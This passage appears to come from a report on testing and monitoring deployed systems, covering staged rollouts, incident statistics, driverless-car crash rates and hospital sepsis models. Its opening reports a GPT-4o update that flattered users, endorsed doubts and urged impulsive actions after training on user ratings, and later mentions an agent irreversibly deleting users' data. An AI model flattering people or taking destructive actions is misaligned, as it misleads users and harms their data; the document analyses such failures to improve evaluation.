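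OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

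A larger trial might not have exposed the model's sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' ratings, and people may rate flattery highly, so more users could have made the ratings more precise without revealing the problem. The update had also added those ratings to the model's training rewards, so the trial used much the same evidence as the training it was meant to check. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

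OpenAI rolled the update back before it fully understood the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes try new versions on volunteers first.

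A company can also release a model despite a decline in its test results. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made factual errors at a higher rate than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though at a lower rate than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results on the day of the release.

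### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes.

| Change | Released | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | Faster but less capable answers | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | 26 March | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
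| An instruction to write less | 16 April | Worse code | 20 April |

As in August 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Two unrelated experiments made the second fault hard to reproduce, and finding its cause took over a week.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 2,900 tasks per version, by the formula above. Anthropic has promised broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce answer quality.

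### What staging misses

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

A trial can reveal only faults whose triggers occur during it. Suppose a fault occurs only at pumping stations with tall tanks, and two of a utility's 100 stations have them. If engineers choose five stations at random for the trial, the chance of including a tall tank is about 10%. Deliberately choosing varied stations improves the odds if the engineers know which differences matter, but the trial will still miss a fault triggered by storms if no storm occurs.

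Some harm appears only after a trial ends. A schedule that switches a pump on and off too often may look excellent for two days but wear out the motor within a year. In its first statement on GPT-4o, which Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so engineers can miss them if they run a trial at a quiet time. They can also miss them at a busy time, because a small canary puts little strain on shared equipment. If a new version makes three times as many database queries as the old one, giving it 5% of the traffic raises the total by 10%, but a full release triples it. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had been in service since July before traffic conditions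 exposed it.

Changes that are safe on their own may conflict when combined. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and few teams could test them all. Google recommends small releases and only one canary at a time, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a fault. Isolating the cause is harder with AI models, because developers often combine many training adjustments in one update and can't simply remove one of them from the finished weights.

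Rollback doesn't undo what the new version has already done. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* mentions two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol irreversibly deleted users' data. If an agent can delete files, pay refunds or open valves, the operator needs to limit those actions during the trial, for example by delaying them or requiring a person's approval.

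### When rollback is unavailable

Returning to an old model may not restore the old behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that a model may depend on particular data definitions and search indexes, so the operator has to record and restore them together with the model. Restoring only some of these parts, or restoring them on only some machines, can create a new fault, much as an incomplete rollout did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

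An operator that rents a model may have no old version to return to. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) points out that providers change hosted models without changing the version name. It proposes that operators run their own tests and block any update that fails. They can do this only if the provider still offers the earlier version. Otherwise they need a fallback, such as another model or a person. Providers also withdraw old models. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints from users who consider the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

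### Urgent security patches

Staging gives attackers more time to exploit any flaw that the new version repairs. CrowdStrike sends out security settings 10 to 12 times a day in response to new threats, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. The number of patches is also growing. In its monthly reviews of Microsoft's security updates, CrowdStrike counted 415 vulnerabilities in August 2026 and 1,252 in November.

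Google's threat researchers reported that attackers study patches to find the flaws being fixed, which is a reason to deploy patches quickly. But CrowdStrike's own update disabled millions of machines without any attacker. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, adds that administrators make more mistakes when they have less time to prepare a patch, so an urgent patch may need a trial more than an ordinary one.

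The best length for a trial depends on the risk of a faulty patch and the risk of an attack while machines wait for it. Suppose a utility has 1,000 machines, and one patch in 200 disables every machine it reaches. Installing each patch on all the machines at once would disable an average of five machines per patch. A four-hour trial on ten machines would reduce this average to 0.05 if it always revealed the fault, but would leave the other 990 unprotected for four hours. If a break-in is as harmful as a crash, the trial is worthwhile unless attackers break into more than about one in 800 unprotected machines per hour.

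For a two-week trial, the limit is about one in 67,000 per hour. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a crash, both limits are a tenth as high. A short trial is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, especially because a patch that crashes machines usually does so soon after installation.

The utility can also switch off the vulnerable function until the trial ends, or reserve immediate patching for flaws that attackers are already using. Only one of November's 1,252 vulnerabilities was a zero-day, meaning it became known before a patch was available. But the utility can't safely leave the others unpatched for long once their patches are public.

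## Failure counts from deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Some faults get through every test and trial and cause failures only after release. A record of these failures is direct evidence of how the system behaves in real conditions, but to calculate a failure rate, the operator also needs to know how much people used the system.

### Why a count is not a rate

Exposure is the amount of use, such as hours, miles or requests, over which an operator counts failures. If E is the exposure, λ the failure rate per unit of use and q the share of failures that somebody reports, the expected number of reports is

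N = E × λ × q.

Suppose a utility's billing agent handles a million requests in a year and fails on 100 of them, and customers report a tenth of the failures. The utility receives ten reports that year and 40 the next. The agent's failure rate may have quadrupled, but it could also have fallen by 80%. That would be the case if the agent handled ten million requests in the second year and failed on 200 of them, and customers reported a fifth of the failures.

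Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts of AI incidents mix these three quantities. They also show that the counts depend heavily on what is treated as one incident. They searched a public database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of conversations therefore rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Much of that increase may reflect what a company chose to disclose.

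### Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and volunteers, listed 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor based on news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only incidents that someone has published or chosen to report.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that reliance on the media skews the data towards large English-speaking companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have very many users, so the ranking is poor evidence that their systems fail more often. Public interest in AI also increases the number of reports, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), but individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes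 routine.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where the news-based AI Incident Database can be checked against mandatory records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly collision reports with the database's driverless-car incidents. The correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

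Abraham and colleagues also calculated the number of incidents per mile driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate fell while the number of incidents stayed flat, and they conclude that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. The evidence that the rate fell is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

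Incident records are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events involving AI agents. In 336 of them an agent based on generative AI took an action, and 81 of these (24%) caused actual harm. Harmless failures seldom become public, so 24% is not an estimate of how often agents' actions, or even their failures, cause harm. But the registry does show a gap in testing. It includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, whereas an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark for agents.

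Mandatory reporting could reduce the reliance on news, but Mengesha and colleagues found few legal duties to report as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events. A draft of the EU's code of practice called for developers' reports to include a root cause analysis, which news reports can rarely supply. These reports would not be enough to calculate a failure rate unless companies also reported how much people used their systems.

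### What 479 disengagements show

California also collects reports of disengagements, occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie analysed 479 disengagements from four companies, covering December 2017 to November 2019. These data are too old to describe today's cars, but they include mileage, so they can be used to calculate a disengagement rate. The mileages and intervals below follow from the published estimates.

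| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

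To estimate each company's trend, Pan, Hong and Xie used a Poisson model that allows for mileage. If a company drives x miles in month t, the expected number of disengagements is

μ = x × e^(α + βt).

Here α sets the starting rate per mile, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative β means the rate is falling. For Waymo, the estimate of β was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011.

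That standard error is correct only if the monthly counts vary as much as a Poisson model predicts, with a variance equal to the mean. Real failures often come in clusters. A badly marked construction site might cause ten disengagements in a week, and those ten would reveal less about the car's general reliability than ten in different places. Variation beyond what the model predicts is called overdispersion. Pan, Hong and Xie measured it by comparing each month's actual count, y, with the expected count:

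φ = Σ [(y − μ)² / μ] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters).

A φ of about 1 fits the Poisson model. Waymo's was 2.03, so its counts had about twice the expected variance, and its 224 disengagements carried about as much information as 110 independent ones. The correction multiplies the standard error by √φ:

0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016.

With the original standard error, the 95% interval for Waymo's monthly change was −4.2% to +0.1%, so the evidence of improvement was already borderline. The corrected standard error widens the interval to −5.1% to +1.0%, which compounds over two years to anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring Waymo's cars rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the same correction.

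The correction makes the uncertainty estimate more realistic but doesn't explain the clusters. Changes in the fleet or its routes could have produced them. If engineers had traced many of the disengagements to one construction site, they could have assessed that site separately and estimated the rate elsewhere more precisely.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger. The count includes unnecessary takeovers by cautious test drivers and omits hazards that drivers miss. A falling rate may reveal little about rare, severe accidents. Cruise's rate fell markedly in these data, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October.

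### Crash rates without a driver

Newer studies compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the Waymo paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate.

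*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation, published the study as a preprint, before peer review.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
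|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes worth reporting to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | No useful estimate |

The evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes overall than human drivers is strong, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to show whether it is better or worse around them. The absence of fatal crashes is also only weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with about a 33% chance of having none.

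The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. US regulators required companies to report any physical contact, however slight, and the study's sample contains 372 such incidents with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them would give about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. To make the comparison fairer, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and kept the 64 that a reasonable person would or might have reported. Counting only the 25 they were confident about would give 0.5 per million miles. The regulators raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so later counts may fall even if the cars are no safer.

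Other differences between the two groups could affect the comparison. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, but adjusting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which is not available. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Crash rates also exclude failures without a collision, such as robotaxis that stall during a power cut.

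The study could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. But if a company's cars have a higher share of rear-end collisions than human drivers do, that may only be because they have fewer crashes of other kinds.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, close to the 275 million fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars match human drivers. But Waymo's miles cover many versions of the software and many kinds of street, so the total can't be treated as a single test of the current car.

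### How companies use AI agents

Nobody has a comparable operating record for AI agents. Surveys can't supply one, but they show the conditions in which agents work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. It bases its main results on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies widely by question.

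| Question | Answers | Number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps an agent takes before a person intervenes | At most ten for 68%; fewer than five for 47% | 60 |
| Main users | Employees 52%, outside customers 40%, other software 8% | 67 |
| How teams check results (several answers allowed) | People 74%, another language model 52%, fixed rules 42% | 31 |
| Greatest difficulty | Core technical performance for 38% | 29 |

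The finding that reliability is the greatest difficulty rests on 11 of 29 respondents, whose answers fell under "core technical performance", a category that also includes speed, scale and computing resources. Even for a random sample of 29, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 23% to 56%.

Companies can use agents they don't fully trust by limiting what the agents do. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had agents follow a largely fixed sequence of tasks, and six gave agents read-only access. In one case, an agent investigated faults in computer systems and wrote a report, but engineers made any repairs. Fifteen teams had no standard set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Some failures take a long time to appear. A team with an agent for insurance claims learned of mistakes only when they led to financial losses or delayed a patient's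 approval.

The performance of these systems therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the agents, so a good record under supervision is weak evidence that an agent can work alone. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of them. The company sees a failure rate of 0.2%, but if it removes the reviewer, the rate rises to 2%.

The sample probably favours successful projects. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, a Berkeley conference, an online course and a meetup for people with agents in production. Companies could refuse interviews, and teams that had abandoned their agents were unlikely to be represented in the 86 responses. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers had not yet audited the systems. They describe their results as evidence of how practitioners work rather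 than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Writing a reliability case

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend writing a reliability case, the argument that supports a reliability claim, before giving an AI system more autonomy. Their example covers the California disengagements and states the intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, measures, evidence, monitoring and limits. A reliability case for a water utility's learned pump controller could include the same elements.

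| Element | Pump controller |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Keep the water in each tank between 1 and 4.6 metres |
| Operating envelope | 40 named five-metre tanks, with the present pumps and sensors and demand no higher than the previous record |
| Failure | The water falls below 1 metre, or the backup has to stop the pump at 4.6 metres |
| Claim | At most seven failures per 100,000 tank-hours |
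| Evidence | 12 failures in a year (350,400 tank-hours) with one version of the model |
| Monitoring | Log every water level and backup intervention, and check the sensors against a second gauge |
| Evidence expires when | The utility retrains the model, changes a pump or sensor, adds a tank or exceeds the demand limit, or a failure remains unexplained |

Twelve failures in 350,400 tank-hours is a rate of 3.4 per 100,000. The utility claims a higher limit because its failures came in clusters. Five occurred in one stormy month, four in another and one in each of three other months, leaving seven months without any. The average is one a month, so

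φ = (16 + 9 + 0 + 7) / 11 ≈ 2.9.

The standard error of the total is then √(2.9 × 12), or about 5.9 failures. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 23.6 failures, or 6.7 per 100,000 tank-hours, which the utility rounds up to seven. Without the correction, it would have claimed 5.4. The calculation is rough because the utility has only 12 failures from which to estimate the variation.

A yearly average would be misleading if storms caused the clusters. The failure rate was about 15 per 100,000 tank-hours in the two stormy months and one per 100,000 in the other ten. If engineers confirm that storms were responsible, the utility can make separate reliability claims for each kind of weather, or use a simpler controller during storms. If they don't know the cause, the utility can't tell whether a wetter year would double its failures.

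The utility includes unexplained failures among the events that make its evidence expire because they may be the first sign of an unnoticed change. A thirteenth failure would barely alter the calculated rate, but if there were no storm to explain it, the utility would have to check that the controller was still operating within its envelope before relying on last year's figures.

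## Healthcare: studies of AI tools in use

A hospital has less control over the conditions in which it uses an AI tool than a water utility does, because its patients, treatments and record-keeping keep changing. The utility can check much of its controller's operating envelope by reading gauges and listing its pumps. Doctors also act on the AI tool's output, which changes the outcomes the hospital would use to judge the tool. Researchers have encountered both problems in studies of software that predicts sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection that damages the organs.

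### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk. It is far simpler than a neural network, but it is proprietary, and Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports researchers' concerns about its opacity.

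Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed the other 67%. Doctors had not given antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, and these were the cases where an alert could have helped most.

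The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's tool, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

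*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sepsis model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore get credit for a high score after a doctor had started treatment. The model had largely learned to recognise when doctors suspected sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported success rate of 87% fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

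Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. An association in one hospital group is weak evidence that the alerts caused the reduction, but the Michigan study did not measure deaths.

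### How the model could underperform unnoticed

Hospitals commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Without such a test, staff would have difficulty noticing that a model performs poorly. If a doctor treated 12 patients with sepsis in a year, the model would miss eight at Michigan's rate. The doctor would find most of those eight from symptoms and laboratory results, and would have no reason to check whether an alert had come first.

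False alarms are easier to see, but staff expect some from any screening tool and can't tell how many are too many unless somebody counts them across the whole hospital. An alert that arrives just after a doctor has ordered antibiotics seems to confirm that the model works. Eventually people may stop looking at the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

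One hospital's result is also a poor guide to another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. At the bottom of that range, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made that adjustment. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

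| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. But in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

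The thresholds differ so much that hospitals can't safely copy them from one another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the new version is unreliable without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

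Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version silently, as in shadow running, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Neither study of the new version measured whether its alerts save lives.

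### Why the origin of a clinical failure is hard to establish

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the original sepsis model's alerts because nurses were receiving too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after COVID-19 reached each of four health systems. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

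Part of that rise came from cancelled operations, which left the hospitals with 35% fewer patients, and those who stayed were sicker. With alerts steady at 953 a day, the drop in patients would have raised the share to about 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day. The new patients may have been ill enough to justify the extra alerts, or the model may have mistaken COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right. Michigan could stop the alerts without knowing this, but would need to find out before deciding whether the model required repair.

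A change in how common a disease is can make an unchanged model look broken. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the share of them who trigger an alert, and f the share of other patients who trigger one, the share of alerts that are correct is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of other patients. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients as sepsis becomes less common.

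| | 6% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 360 | 120 |
| False alerts | 470 | 490 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 43% | 20% |

The model responds to each kind of patient exactly as before, but the share of correct alerts has fallen by more than half. The model has not failed, so retraining it would not fix a fault. The hospital might still want to change how it uses the alerts, since nurses now check five patients, instead of two or three, to find one case.

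The AUC depends on which patients the hospital sees, though not on how common sepsis is. At Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 overall, using the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were easy to rank. If another clinic took over the minor cases, the hospital's AUC would fall even if the model stayed the same.

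Other causes can look like a deteriorating model. Switching between the three definitions of sepsis would immediately change the AUC. A slow laboratory could delay the blood counts that the new version relies on. A new antibiotic policy would change what an antibiotic order, one of the old version's inputs, indicates about a patient. Dutta and colleagues found no sign of drift in weekly results, but they followed one fixed version for less than six months.

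Successful alerts can also make a model look less accurate, because early treatment can prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose that, in the hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, early treatment prevents organ damage in 40 of the 120 patients with correct alerts. Those patients never meet the definition of sepsis, so the records show 80 correct alerts out of 610, or 13% instead of 20%.

Alerts can distort the records in the other direction too. Wong, Currey and colleagues defined sepsis as organ dysfunction with a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. If that happened with 50 of the 490 false alerts, the records would show 170 correct alerts, or 28% of the total.

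Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They are partly reassured because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced the new version, and because doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old one. However, the rate could also have stayed constant if prevented cases and wrongly added ones cancelled out. A silent test like Dutta and colleagues' avoids both distortions, but the four health systems could not run one because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

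### Recalls and adverse events

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises nearly all medical devices that contain AI through a procedure called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The procedure does not require a trial on new patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Among the 60 recalled devices, those without reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about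 two for those tested on past or new patients. Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early. But these companies' devices may also have been used more, and the study did not measure use.

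An AI device can also be recalled when its AI has not failed. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to delay or loss of function, either of which could involve the AI, a sensor or ordinary software. They attributed another 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had nothing to do with a model.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also draws on manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries and adverse event reports submitted to the FDA. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled. The table lists some of the problems in those reports and notices. A device may appear in more than one row.

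| Reported problem | Devices | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the device | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Wrong or unexpected output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| No device or problem identified | 16 | 5 (31%) |

These categories don't show whether the AI was at fault. "Computer software" covers both AI and conventional programs. Problems of use include cases where staff did not use the software as the manufacturer expected, and a manufacturer and a hospital could easily disagree about whether to blame the staff or the design. Recalls were more common among devices that combined software with equipment (12%) than among software sold on its own (2%), which suggests that hardware contributed to many of the recalls.

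Half of the 18 devices with "insufficient information" reports were later recalled. Ren and colleagues suggest that vague reports may conceal serious malfunctions. With so few devices, the estimated increase in risk of about threefold is very uncertain (95% interval 0.9 to 12.9 times). A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a device is safe, because 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report or notice in either collection.

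The evidence on clinical validation is weaker here than in Lee and colleagues' study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. In the full statistical model, devices whose documents left it unclear whether a study had been done had 1.39 times the recall risk of those with one, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) is consistent with no difference. However, that model adjusted for problems reported after release. If poor testing leads to problems in use, which then lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide part of the harm from poor testing.

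### Doctors as the fallback

When an AI tool fails in a hospital, doctors usually take over, but they may have lost some skill by relying on the tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The doctors who perform colonoscopies, called endoscopists, look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous.

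*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

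The study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 17% of low-risk ones, and half of the patients are high-risk. The detection rate is then 28.5%. If doctors start using AI mostly for high-risk patients, so that only a quarter of the remaining patients are high-risk, the rate without AI falls to about 23% with no loss of skill. The fall in the study remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other recorded factors, but they couldn't adjust for factors that nobody recorded. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

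Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
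|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

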